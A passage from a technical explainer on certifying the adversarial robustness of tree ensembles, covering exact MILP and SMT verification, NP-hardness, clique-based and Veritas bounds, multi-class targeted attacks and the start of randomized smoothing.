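| p2 ≤ p1 | An x1 of at most 0.4 is also at most 0.6 |
| a1 + b1 = 1, a2 + b2 = 1, a3 + b3 = 1 | Each tree has exactly one active leaf |
| a1 = p1, a2 = p2, a3 = p3 | The active leaf agrees with the test |
| (a1 − b1) + (b2 − a2) + (0.5a3 − b3) ≤ 0 | The total score gives the wrong class |
| 0.1p2 + 0.1(1 − p1) ≤ r | r is at least the shift in x1 |
| 0.4(1 − p3) ≤ r | r is at least the shift in x2 |

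The fifth constraint works because x1 does not have to move to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 (p1 = 1, p2 = 0), but has to move by 0.1 in either direction to leave that interval.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Replacing each a by the matching p, and each b by 1 − p, turns the misclassification constraint into

2p1 − 2p2 + 1.5p3 ≤ 1

Since p2 cannot exceed p1, the first two terms add up to at least 0. If p3 were 1, the left side would be at least 1.5, so p3 must be 0 and r must be at least 0.4. Setting p1 = p2 = 1 satisfies the remaining constraints, so the minimum is 0.4.

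Without the first constraint, which keeps the thresholds consistent, the solver could choose p1 = 0, p2 = 1 and p3 = 1 and return r = 0.2. No input matches this choice, because x1 would have to be both above 0.6 and at most 0.4. In general, the program sorts the thresholds for each feature and requires that an input passing the test at one threshold also passes it at every higher one.

Deeper trees need slightly more elaborate links between tests and leaves. In the single tree with leaves A to D, let p, q and s be the outcomes of the tests x1 ≤ 0.6, x2 ≤ 0.9 and x2 ≤ 0.7. Using A to D for the leaf variables as well, the constraints are

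A + B = p = 1 − (C + D)

A ≤ q ≤ 1 − B

C ≤ s ≤ 1 − D

The first line is an equation because every input reaches the root test. The other two are inequalities because an input reaches only one of the lower tests. For example, if C is active, A and B are both 0, and the second line doesn't restrict q. The consistency constraint s ≤ q still applies because the tests for s and q both use x2.

Kantchelian and colleagues require only the test variables to be whole numbers. Once these are fixed, the constraints force each leaf variable to be 0 or 1, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on. To avoid trying every assignment, the solver first solves an easier version in which the variables may take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on r. In the three-tree example, this bound is about 0.133, with p3 = 2/3. The solver then branches on p3, splitting the problem into two cases, p3 =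 1 and p3 = 0. The first has no solution, and the second gives r = 0.4 with whole-number values, so the search ends after one split. On larger models, the solver keeps splitting and drops any case whose lower bound is no better than the best solution it already has. The running time depends mostly on how early it can drop cases.

The same program handles other norms. For ℓ1, the objective adds up the shifts instead of taking the largest, and for ℓ2 it adds up their squares. The objective can also count how many features change. Further constraints can exclude impossible inputs. For example, if a dataset represents occupation by a row of features with a single 1 and 0 everywhere else, one equation keeps the adversary from choosing two occupations.

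The result is exact only up to a small numerical tolerance. Kantchelian and colleagues push the altered input 0.0001 past the threshold, which is about the solver's precision. This margin hardly matters when r* is 0.4, but it is a tenth of r* when r* is 0.001.

### What exact values revealed about tree ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Their boosted ensemble had 1,000 trees and a test error of 0.25%, and their random forest had 80 trees and a test error of 0.20%. For each of 100 images that every model classified correctly, they computed the smallest change that would reverse each model's prediction. The two tree ensembles were the least robust models under all four distance measures they tried, although they were about as accurate as the neural network.

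The comparison is not quite fair to the trees, because their values are exact while those for the neural network and a kernel-based classifier are only upper bounds from an attack. The conclusion still holds up fairly well. Another classifier, built from 60 linear functions and also solved exactly, was as accurate as the random forest but clearly more robust, with results similar to the neural network's.

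### Finding r* or checking one perturbation size

The MILP as written finds r*, but measuring adversarial accuracy at one ε only requires checking whether any harmful point lies within that distance. The verifier can drop the objective, add the limits on each feature as constraints, and look for any solution. Gerlach and colleagues call this version "potentially much easier".

There are two reasons for this. If the input is vulnerable, the solver can stop at the first adversarial example it finds, without proving that it is the closest. The limits on each feature also determine the outcomes of many tests before the search begins. At ε = 0.2 in the three-tree example, x2 cannot rise above 0.7, so p3 must be 1. The misclassification constraint then fails, and the solver doesn't have to branch.

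The yes-or-no version can still be slow when ε is close to r*. For a robust input, the solver has to exclude every combination within reach, and a larger box contains more of them. The two problems are about equally hard in terms of worst-case growth, because a binary search over ε can find r* to a given precision with only a few yes-or-no checks. Computing r* is more useful for assessing the same model at many values of ε. Once r* is known for every correctly classified test input, adversarial accuracy at any ε can be calculated by counting the inputs whose r* is greater than ε.

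Gerlach and colleagues combined the two approaches to find the ε at which an adversary succeeds on 10% of the inputs that a random forest classifies correctly. They adjusted the settings of SCIP, an open-source solver, to prioritize finding any solution. For each input, they also kept the smallest successful perturbation found so far. If it was below the next ε to be tested, they knew the adversary could succeed at that ε without running the solver again.

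### Encoding the trees as logical formulas

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver offers another route to exact answers. It is a program that checks whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true, including formulas that contain arithmetic. Trees translate into such formulas directly, because each test is an if-then-else expression. The attack on the three-tree example at ε = 0.2 becomes

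if(x1 ≤ 0.6, 1, −1) + if(x1 ≤ 0.4, −1, 1) + if(x2 ≤ 0.9, 0.5, −1) ≤ 0

with x1 and x2 both between 0.3 and 0.7. The solver answers "unsat", which means that no values satisfy the formula and the input is therefore robust. At ε = 0.45, it would answer "sat" and supply a harmful point such as (0.65, 0.92).

The formula can also describe regions that are not centred on a test input. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. One was an ensemble of 100 trees built with the gradient-boosting library XGBoost, with four features and 2,380 leaves in total. Kumar used the SMT solver Z3 to search the whole normal range of the data for violations of four rules from geotechnical engineering. The model was 82.5% accurate but broke all four rules. One rule was that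 a site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres should not be classed as likely to slide, and Z3 found a violation at 5.001 metres.

Another rule requires that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. Checking this rule directly is slower, because the solver has to compare the model's output at two inputs. For a model that Kumar had retrained to obey the rule, the direct check took 480 seconds, while checks of the other rules typically took under 5 seconds. But if the rule holds for every tree, it also holds for their sum, so the solver can check the trees one at a time, which took 0.6 seconds in total. This shortcut rarely works for robustness, because individual trees usually change their output somewhere in the allowed box, and whether the class changes depends only on their sum.

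An exact solver proves properties of the formula it receives, so the formula must match the deployed model. XGBoost stores numbers in 32-bit precision, while Z3 calculates exactly, so Kumar rounded the thresholds and inputs in the formula to 32 bits. The formula must also include a constant that XGBoost stores separately from its trees, because leaving it out would shift every score. Kumar ran every violation through the real model to confirm it. This can catch incorrect "sat" answers but not incorrect "unsat" answers, which produce no input to test.

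### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that exact verification of tree ensembles is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds them in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem could be adapted to solve all the others, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

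The proof encodes 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, as a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to choose truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if it is above 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree with three levels of tests. With 13 clauses, the leaf for inputs that break the clause has the value −13, and every other leaf has the value +1. If an input satisfies every clause, its total score is 13. If it breaks at least one, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the puzzle.

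This result also reflects the difference between attacks and certificates. Running the model once confirms an adversarial example, but no one knows whether every robust input has a similarly short proof of its robustness. The solver may have to check an enormous number of cases, and its record of that search can be as long as the search itself.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and ordinary training does not aim to produce worst-case ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues solved the program for the boosted ensemble and the random forest in their comparison. However, when they trained a boosted ensemble on adversarial examples to make it more robust, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. Gerlach and colleagues found that verification time for random forests grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Developers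 can design the training to produce ensembles that are easy to verify.

### Verification as a search for cliques

Chen and colleagues locate the difficulty more precisely by turning verification into a graph problem. They represent the leaves of all trees as points, leave out every leaf that is more than ε away from the input, and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so in an ensemble of K trees, a possible combination of leaves is a K-clique, a set of K points that are all connected to each other. The input is vulnerable if the leaf values in some K-clique add up to the wrong class.

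In the three-tree example at ε = 0.2, the graph contains both leaves of Tree 1, both leaves of Tree 2 and the lower leaf of Tree 3. The Tree 3 leaf is connected to all four others. Of the four possible connections between Trees 1 and 2, only the one between "above 0.6" and "up to 0.4" is missing. This leaves three cliques, which are the three combinations with scores of 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5.

The method relies on a property of axis-aligned boxes: if every two boxes in a collection overlap, some point lies in all of them. Rectangles placed at different angles can lack this property. For example, three long, thin ones that form a triangle overlap in pairs but have no point in common. Axis-aligned boxes have the property because each box covers an interval of each feature. For any one feature, every interval overlaps the one with the highest lower end, so they all extend beyond that end. Points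 just above it therefore lie in all the intervals. Choosing such a value for every feature gives a point in all the boxes.

The allowed region under ℓ∞ is itself a box, so the same argument covers it. Under ℓ2, the argument fails because the allowed region is round. In the three-tree example, an adversary limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.405 can move x1 above 0.6 or x2 above 0.9, but not both, because that takes a distance of about 0.412.

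Chen and colleagues list the cliques by starting with the first two trees and recording each pair of overlapping leaves and the box they share. They then compare these boxes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on. The algorithm drops a pair as soon as it finds that the leaves don't overlap, which also rules out every larger combination containing that pair. Stopping before combining all the trees gives an approximate certificate.

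The time for exact verification is at most

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

where K is the number of trees, n is the largest number of leaves in any tree, and d is the number of features. The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors. The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The second counts the regions into which the leaf boxes can divide the input space. There are at most Kn leaf boxes, and each has two ends along every feature. That makes at most 2Kn cuts per feature, and so roughly (2Kn)^d regions.

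For 100 trees with eight leaves each, the second term is about 2.6 million with two features, which a computer can handle easily. With eight features, it is about 4 × 10^25. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it exceeds the first term, which is about 2 × 10^90. The formula therefore guarantees a fast answer only for models with very few features or very few trees. The actual number of cliques can be far below either limit, because perturbations can't reach most leaves when ε is small.

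Both the clique search and the MILP extend to more than two classes. Boosted models for ten digits usually have a separate group of trees for each digit, and they predict the digit whose trees have the highest total. To check whether the adversary can make the model classify a 3 as an 8, the verifier takes the trees for those two digits and reverses the sign of one group's outputs, which produces a two-class problem. It repeats this for each of the nine wrong digits, and r* is the smallest of the nine results.

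### Ensembles of stumps

Exact verification under ℓ∞ is fast if every tree has only one test. Andriushchenko and Hein use the fact that each stump depends on a single feature, so the total score splits into separate parts, one for each feature:

F(x) = G_1(x1) + G_2(x2) + … + G_d(xd)

Here G_k is the sum of all stumps that test feature k. Under ℓ∞, moving one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The adversary can therefore make each part as low as possible on its own, and the lowest total is the sum of these minimums. For an input in the positive class,

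lowest F within ε = (lowest G_1 within ε of x1) + … + (lowest G_d within ε of xd)

All three trees in the example are stumps. Trees 1 and 2 test x1, and together they contribute 0 up to 0.4, 2 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 above 0.6. At ε = 0.2, the algorithm starts at the lower end of the allowed range, x1 = 0.3, where their contribution is 0. It adds 2 when it passes 0.4 and subtracts 2 when it passes 0.6, so the minimum is 0. No threshold for x2 lies within the allowed range, so the contribution from x2 stays at 0.5. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.5, and the algorithm has shown that the input is robust without considering any combination of leaves.

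For T stumps, the slowest step is sorting the thresholds, which takes O(T log T) time. The same method also gives r*. As ε grows, the lowest score can change only when a perturbation of size ε can cross another threshold, so there are at most T values of ε to check. In the example, these are 0.1 and 0.4. The lowest score is 0.5 just above ε = 0.1 and −1 just above ε = 0.4, which again gives r* = 0.4. Checking all T values takes O(T² log T) time.

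Deeper trees don't split up in this way. In the tree with leaves A to D, the effect of raising x2 to 0.8 depends on whether x1 is above 0.6, so the best value for each feature can't be chosen separately. Stumps avoid this problem, but an ensemble of them can't represent interactions between features, such as a high income mattering only for applicants with little debt.

### Stumps under other norms

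The shortcut for stumps also depends on the norm. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, the features share a single perturbation budget, so changing one leaves less for the rest. Wang and colleagues proved that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete under these norms and every other ℓp norm with p above 0 and below infinity.

Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a traveller chooses items with a high enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a feature with one stump. The distance to the stump's threshold represents the item's weight, and the drop in score after crossing it represents the item's value. Changing the class within the budget is then equivalent to choosing valuable enough items within the weight limit. In the three-tree example under ℓ1, changing x1 costs 0.1 and lowers the score by 2, while changing x2 costs 0.4 and lowers it by 1.5. The score starts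 at 2.5, so the adversary needs both changes and r* is 0.5. The choice is easy with two features, but with 50 there are about 10^15 possible selections.

The problem becomes easy again under ℓ0, which counts the features the adversary changes, however far each one moves. Every changed feature counts equally, so the verifier can compute the largest drop in score that each feature allows and take the biggest drops first. In the example, the lowest score the adversary can reach is 0.5 by changing one feature and −1 by changing both. The input therefore withstands any change to a single feature.

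| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ0 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and other ℓp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Ensemble of stumps | O(T log T) | O(T + d log d) | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For stumps under ℓ1 and ℓ2, Wang and colleagues also give a faster method that restricts distances to multiples of a small step. The rounding favours the adversary, so the method remains sound, but it may fail to certify an input that is barely robust.

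## Approximate certificates for tree ensembles

To produce an approximate certificate, the verifier replaces the real adversary with a stronger one whose best move is quick to compute. This simplification is called a relaxation. If the stronger adversary can't change the prediction, the real one can't either, so the input is robust. If the stronger adversary succeeds, it may have used a move that the real one can't make, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". The more of these impossible moves the relaxation allows, the more often the verifier fails to certify inputs that are robust.

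### Adding up the worst leaves

The simplest relaxation for tree ensembles, from Andriushchenko and Hein, lets the adversary choose a different altered input for each tree. A real adversary has to submit the same altered input to all of them. For an input in the positive class, this gives

lowest F within ε ≥ (lowest v_1 within ε) + … + (lowest v_T within ε)

At the allowed point where the total score F is lowest, each tree's value is at least the lowest value that the tree takes anywhere in the allowed region. Adding this up over all trees gives the inequality. If the right-hand side is above 0, every allowed point has a positive score and the input is certified. For an input in the negative class, the verifier instead adds up each tree's highest value in the region and checks that the total is at most 0.

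The bound is quick to compute. For each tree, the verifier finds the lowest value among the leaves whose boxes are within ε of the input. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, it checks 800 leaves instead of about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The method works under any norm for which the distance from a point to a box is easy to compute.

In the three-tree example, the input (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 2.5, and its exact r* is 0.4. At ε = 0.2, x1 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Tree 1 falls to −1 if x1 rises above 0.6, and Tree 2 falls to −1 if x1 drops to 0.4 or below. Tree 3 stays at +0.5, because x2 can't get past 0.7. The bound is therefore

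−1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5

and the verifier answers "unknown", although the lowest score the adversary can really reach is 0.5. The −1.5 depends on x1 being above 0.6 for Tree 1 and at most 0.4 for Tree 2. At ε = 0.1, x1 can still reach 0.4 but can't exceed 0.6, so the bound is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the input is certified. Any larger ε brings both bad leaves within reach. The method therefore certifies this input up to 0.1, a quarter of its true r*.

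The bound is exact when a single altered input takes every tree to its worst reachable leaf. Under ℓ∞, this always happens if no two trees use the same feature, because the adversary can then set each tree's features independently. The bound is loose when reaching the worst leaves of different trees requires moving a shared feature in opposite directions, as with Trees 1 and 2.

How far the bound is from the exact error depends on how the model was trained. Andriushchenko and Hein compared the two for boosted trees of depth 4 on eight two-class datasets. For ordinary models, the bound overstated the robust test error by up to 10.4 percentage points. The largest gap was for a model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. Its exact error at ε = 0.3 was 89.6% but the bound was 100%, so the bound certified none of the roughly one tenth of test images that were robust. For models that Andriushchenko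 and Hein had trained to be robust, the bound overstated the error by at most 0.5 points.

Their training method helps explain the small gap, because it minimises a loss computed from the bound. This is practical because each new tree adds only one term to the sum, so the training program can keep a running total for each training input. The resulting thresholds are also harder to cross. In the robust model for 2s and 6s, almost all thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7, while more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. An adversary who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't move those pixels across a threshold in that range, and a tree with only one reachable leaf adds no error to the bound.

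### Merging trees in groups

Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by making the adversary use the same altered input for several trees at a time. Their method builds on the clique formulation of exact verification, in which a possible combination of leaves is a set of leaf boxes that all overlap. It works as follows:

1. Remove every leaf that is more than ε away from the input.
2. Divide the trees into small groups, for example pairs.
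3. In each group, list the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. For each combination, record the shared box and the sum of the leaf values.
4. Add up the lowest sums from all groups. If the total is above 0, certify the input.
5. Otherwise, treat each group as a single large tree whose leaves are the combinations just listed, and repeat from step 2.

The merging can be repeated because the overlap of several boxes is also a box, so a merged group has the same form as an ordinary tree. Without merging, the method gives the tree-by-tree bound.

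Merging Trees 1 and 2 in the example at ε = 0.2 leaves three combinations:

| Range of x1 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The merge removes the combination worth −2, which made the tree-by-tree bound so low, because its boxes don't overlap. The lowest sum is now 0 and Tree 3 adds 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, which certifies the input. The bound stays at 0.5 until ε exceeds 0.4, when Tree 3 can fall to −1 and the bound drops to −1 as well. One merge therefore recovers the exact r* of 0.4.

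How much the bound improves depends on which trees are merged. Merging Trees 2 and 3 would have left the bound at −1.5, since they use different features and all their reachable leaves overlap. Under ℓ∞, merging trees that share no features never improves the bound.

Each level gives a valid bound, so a user can stop the verifier at a time limit and take the best bound found by then. Merging removes only combinations that no input can reach, so the bound never falls. If the verifier continues until all the trees are in one group, only possible combinations remain and the bound is exact. Chen and colleagues obtain a lower bound on r* by running the method inside a ten-step binary search over ε.

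Each further level of merging can take far more computation than the last. If every tree has eight leaves, a pair has up to 64 combinations, a group of four has up to 4,096, and a group of eight has up to 16.8 million. An ensemble of 100 trees needs seven levels of pairwise merging to reach the exact answer. The actual numbers are lower, because no allowed perturbation reaches many of the leaves and many boxes don't overlap, but in practice the verifier often has to stop after a few levels.

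Chen and colleagues also describe a way to tighten the bound that each level can give. The verifier goes through the groups in order and requires each chosen leaf to overlap the one chosen just before it, instead of simply adding up the lowest value in each group. It keeps the lowest running total for each leaf, so a single pass is enough. In the example, this finds the bound of 0.5 without any merging if the trees are in the order 1, 2, 3, because the two conflicting trees are adjacent. In the order 1, 3, 2, Tree 3 separates them and the bound goes back to −1.5.

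The allowed region can be any axis-aligned box, not just the ℓ∞ box around an input, so a user can set different limits for each feature, or let one feature take any value while the rest stay fixed. If the verifier certifies the input in the second case, changing that feature alone can't change the prediction. Chen and colleagues used this on MNIST to map which pixels could change a model's decision. The map of an ordinary model contained some pixels where a very small change might be enough, but the map of a robustly trained model contained none.

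### Linear-programming relaxation

One can also relax the exact mixed-integer program to a linear program by letting its 0-or-1 variables take any value from 0 to 1. A solver can find the linear program's minimum in polynomial time, and this minimum is a lower bound on r*.

In the three-tree example, this minimum is about 0.133, with the outcome of the test x2 ≤ 0.9 set to 2/3. Tree 3 then contributes two-thirds of +0.5 and one-third of −1, for a total of 0. Trees 1 and 2 cancel out, so the total score is 0 and the program counts the input as misclassified. Crossing the threshold completely would require a perturbation of 0.4, but the program needs only a third of that because it lets the input be partly on each side of the threshold, which is impossible for a real input.

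In the example, this bound is a little better than the tree-by-tree bound, but it does poorly on trained models. On Chen and colleagues' ordinary MNIST model, it averaged 0.003, compared with an exact average of 0.011. It also took 332 seconds per input, almost as long as the 367 seconds for the exact program, so there is little reason to use it on its own.

### One perturbation budget for all features

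Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, all features share one perturbation budget, but the tree-by-tree bound gives the adversary the full budget for each tree. Wang and colleagues developed tighter approximate certificates for these norms, first for ensembles of stumps and then for deeper trees.

For stumps, the total score is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, so the adversary only has to decide how to divide the budget. Wang and colleagues solve this by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer one feature at a time and stores intermediate results in a table. Let D(e, j) be the lowest total that the adversary can reach on the first j features with budget e, and C(s, j) the lowest value of feature j's part if that feature may move by up to s. Under ℓ1,

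D(e, j + 1) = the minimum over s from 0 to e of D(e − s, j) + C(s, j + 1)

The adversary uses s of the budget on the new feature and divides the rest optimally among the earlier ones. Under ℓ2, the squared changes must sum to at most ε², so the table divides the squared budget instead.

Since s can be any real number, the full table would be infinitely large. Wang and colleagues therefore allow only multiples of a small step. Rounding down could miss an attack that is just within the budget, so they round everything up. They first round ε up to a multiple of the step. Then, each time they divide a budget between a new feature and the earlier ones, they round both shares up, which gives the adversary at most one extra step. The adversary in the table is always at least as strong as the real one, so the certificate is sound.

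Under ℓ1, the input in the three-tree example has an r* of 0.5, because the adversary has to move x1 by 0.1 and x2 by 0.4. The input is therefore robust at ε = 0.45. With a step of 0.01, the verifier rounds the budget up to 46 steps and adds one, which makes 47. Crossing both thresholds takes at least 51 steps, 10 for x1 and 41 for x2, so the verifier certifies the input. With a step of 0.2, the budget is four steps, including the extra one. Crossing both thresholds also takes four steps, one for x1 and three for x2, so the verifier returns "unknown".

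A smaller step gives a tighter bound but a larger table. Wang and colleagues tested models of 20 stumps on five datasets, using steps between 0.0002 and 0.01. The certified error was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact error on every dataset, and the method was 40 to 120 times faster than the mixed-integer program.

For deeper trees, Wang and colleagues adapted Chen and colleagues' multi-level method. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, every leaf box in a combination can be within ε of the input even when the region they share is not. Wang and colleagues therefore also computed the distance to the shared region and dropped the combination if that distance was more than ε.

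This also means that merging trees with no features in common can help. At an ℓ1 distance of 0.45 in the example, merging Trees 1 and 2 gives a bound of −1, since their lowest sum is 0 and Tree 3 can fall to −1. If the verifier also merges Tree 3, it drops the two combinations with a score of −1 because they are 0.5 away from the input. The lowest remaining score is 0.5, so the input is certified.

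On four of five datasets under ℓ1, the adapted method gave the same certified error as the exact program. On the fifth, it gave 8.8% instead of the exact 8.6%. It was two to eight times faster. The models had only 20 trees each, and Wang and colleagues had trained them with Andriushchenko and Hein's robust method, so the results are weak evidence about large, ordinarily trained ensembles.

### Veritas: bounds from both sides

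Chen and colleagues' method can prove that an input is robust, but if it stops early without a proof, it doesn't produce an adversarial example either. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2021) point out two further weaknesses. Each merging level takes so much more computation than the last that the method tends to stall after two or three. It also merges all the groups at a level, although most of that work doesn't improve the bound. Their alternative, Veritas, builds one combination of leaves at a time and always works on the most promising one.

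Veritas is based on A*, a standard search algorithm often used for route planning. It starts with no leaves chosen and adds one leaf per tree, keeping only leaves whose boxes overlap those already chosen. For each partial combination, it estimates the lowest score that the adversary could still reach:

estimate = (sum of the leaves chosen so far) + (lowest compatible leaf of each remaining tree)

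The estimate may be too low, because the lowest leaves of the remaining trees may conflict with one another, but it is never too high. Veritas always extends the combination with the lowest estimate, so that estimate is a lower bound on the score of every allowed input, and Veritas can report it at any time. The first complete combination to reach the front of the queue has the lowest possible score, because every other estimate is at least as high.

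At ε = 0.2 in the three-tree example, Veritas starts with no leaf chosen and an estimate of −1.5, the same as the tree-by-tree bound. It then tries both leaves of Tree 1. If x1 is at most 0.6, Tree 1 contributes +1, Tree 2 can still contribute −1, and Tree 3 contributes +0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. If x1 is above 0.6, Tree 1 contributes −1, but Tree 2 can only contribute +1, so with Tree 3's +0.5 the estimate is again 0.5. Both estimates are positive, so Veritas certifies the input after one step.

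At ε = 0.45, the same search ends with a complete combination whose score is −1, for example the one with x1 above 0.6 and x2 above 0.9. Any allowed point in its box, such as (0.65, 0.92), is an adversarial example.

On a large ensemble, A* can take a long time to complete its first combination because it keeps returning to barely started ones, whose estimates are the most optimistic. Veritas therefore also runs a variant that gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. This variant favours nearly complete combinations and soon produces actual inputs. Their scores may not be the lowest possible, but each is an upper bound on the lowest score.

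For a given input and ε, Veritas tightens a lower and an upper bound on the lowest score the adversary can reach. If the lower bound is above 0, the input is certified. If the upper bound is 0 or less, Veritas has found an adversarial example. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", and the user can let the search continue. Running Veritas on a whole test set gives both certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy under the same threat model.

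Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in a preprint of the same paper, compared Veritas with the merging method on a boosted MNIST model. They ran 1,260 binary searches for the smallest perturbation at which a chosen wrong digit could outscore the right one. Each search had ten steps, and each method had up to ten seconds per step. Veritas gave a tighter bound on the score at every step, but this led to a larger certified distance in only 15.5% of the searches. In the others, the two methods certified the same distance, because a tighter bound affects the search only if its sign differs from that of the looser bound. The concrete examples were perhaps more useful, because together with the certificates they showed that Veritas had found the exact distance in 99% of the searches.

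A robustness check is relatively easy for such a search because the box around a single input rules out most leaves. In the preprint's harder tests, both methods had to find the highest output of an ensemble of 25 to 500 trees under random limits on the features. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as merging did. The gap between Veritas's upper and lower bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three of the four datasets, and in 69% of cases on the fourth, HIGGS.

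### When there are more than two classes

All of these methods compare one total with zero, so they apply directly only to models with two classes. For a model with more classes, the usual approach is to check the classes in pairs, treating the difference between two classes' scores as the output of a two-class model. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) proved that this approach can give incorrect results for targeted attacks, in which the adversary wants the model to predict one particular wrong class.

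A targeted attack on class 0 needs a single altered input where class 0 outscores all the other classes. The pairwise checks only show that, for each other class, there is some altered input where class 0 outscores that class. These inputs may be different, and another class may have the highest score at each of them.

Their counterexample is a random forest with three trees and three classes. Each leaf holds a count of votes for each class, and the forest predicts the class with the most total votes.

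| Tree | Condition | Votes for classes 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | age below 40 | 5, 2, 4 |
| Tree 1 | age 40 or above | 5, 18, 12 |
| Tree 2 | height below 200 | 2, 3, 13 |
| Tree 2 | height 200 or above, age below 50 | 3, 17, 3 |
| Tree 2 | height 200 or above, age 50 or above | 5, 0, 0 |
| Tree 3 | BMI below 28 | 8, 1, 1 |
| Tree 3 | BMI 28 or above, height below 200 | 1, 2, 13 |
| Tree 3 | BMI 28 or above, height 200 or above | 1, 17, 2 |

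A person aged 32 with a height of 175 and a BMI of 20 gets 15, 6 and 18 votes for classes 0, 1 and 2. Class 0 beats class 1, but class 2 wins. With a height of 201 instead, the votes are 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2, but class 1 wins. No input is assigned class 0, because class 0 beats class 1 only at heights below 200 and class 2 only at heights of 200 or above. Both pairwise checks still succeed, because each can use a different height, so they wrongly suggest that the adversary can get class 0.

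Pairwise checking can suggest a targeted attack that doesn't exist, but it can't miss one that does. If there is even one other class that class 0 can't beat anywhere in the allowed region, the adversary can't get class 0. The pairwise method is in effect another relaxation, because it lets the adversary use a different altered input for each competing class. When every pairwise check succeeds, the right answer is "unknown", unless one of the inputs found actually gets the target class. Devos and colleagues show this with a second forest, in which three of the class 1 counts are lower by 2. The pairwise checks again return two inputs that don't get class 0, but this time another input, with age 51, height 204 and BMI 20, does get it, with 18, 17 and 13 votes.

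Adversarial accuracy is unaffected, because it counts any wrong prediction as a success for the adversary. The prediction is wrong wherever another class outscores the correct one, whichever class wins, and the input is robust if this happens nowhere in the allowed region. The smallest r* over all the pairs is therefore still correct for ordinary robustness. The paper's introduction reports that robustness checking in multi-class ensembles returns incorrect results 7% to 30% of the time, which is easy to misread as applying to ordinary robustness, but its experiments tested targeted attacks.

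For targeted attacks, the pairwise method was inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted models on six real datasets, and in 9% to 27% for random forests. In these cases, all the pairwise checks succeeded but none of the inputs they found got the target class. In many of them, an attack was possible but the method had failed to produce an example. The attack was impossible in 0% to 16% of all cases for boosted models and in 6% to 21% for random forests, so assuming that an attack exists whenever every pair succeeds would be wrong in those cases.

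To fix the problem, Devos and colleagues extended Veritas to consider all the classes at once. The search looks for the allowed input with the highest value of

(score of the target class) − (highest score of any other class)

and the targeted attack is possible if this value can be above 0. For each partial combination of leaves, the estimate assumes that the remaining trees give the target class their highest reachable values and every other class their lowest. This may be too favourable to the adversary but is never too unfavourable, so the search still finds the true optimum if it has enough time.

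The extra run time depends on the type of model. A boosted model has a separate set of trees for each class, so the new search has to handle every set, while a pairwise check needs only two. On the six real datasets, the new search took between 0.15 and 0.84 seconds per problem on average, compared with at most 0.02 seconds for all the pairwise checks together. In a random forest, every class uses the same trees, and the new search was faster than the pairwise checks on four of the seven datasets. Devos and colleagues kept the ensembles small enough for every search to finish, with 5 to 20 trees per class in the boosted models and 10 to 40 trees in the forests.

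## Certificates based on random noise

The verifiers described so far use the structure of a tree ensemble. Randomized smoothing only requires running the model, so it also works on neural networks that are too large for most other certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class the original model predicts most often for the noisy copies. The paper proves that this class can't change within a certain ℓ2 distance of the input.

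Random draws alone could not prove that the three-tree example was robust, because they can miss a small harmful region. Smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier so that it takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. A small harmful region affects only a few of the votes, so it can't change the result by itself.

### From a vote share to a radius

Let f be the original model, or base classifier. To make a noisy copy of x, the method adds an independent, normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each feature. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to such a copy. With two classes, if the winning class has probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g gives that class to every input within an ℓ2 distance of

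r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so a vote share of 84% certifies a radius of about σ.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier with a vote share of p. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The winner loses the most votes if the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to δ, with the losing class on the side that the cloud moves towards. Its share then falls from p to

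Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

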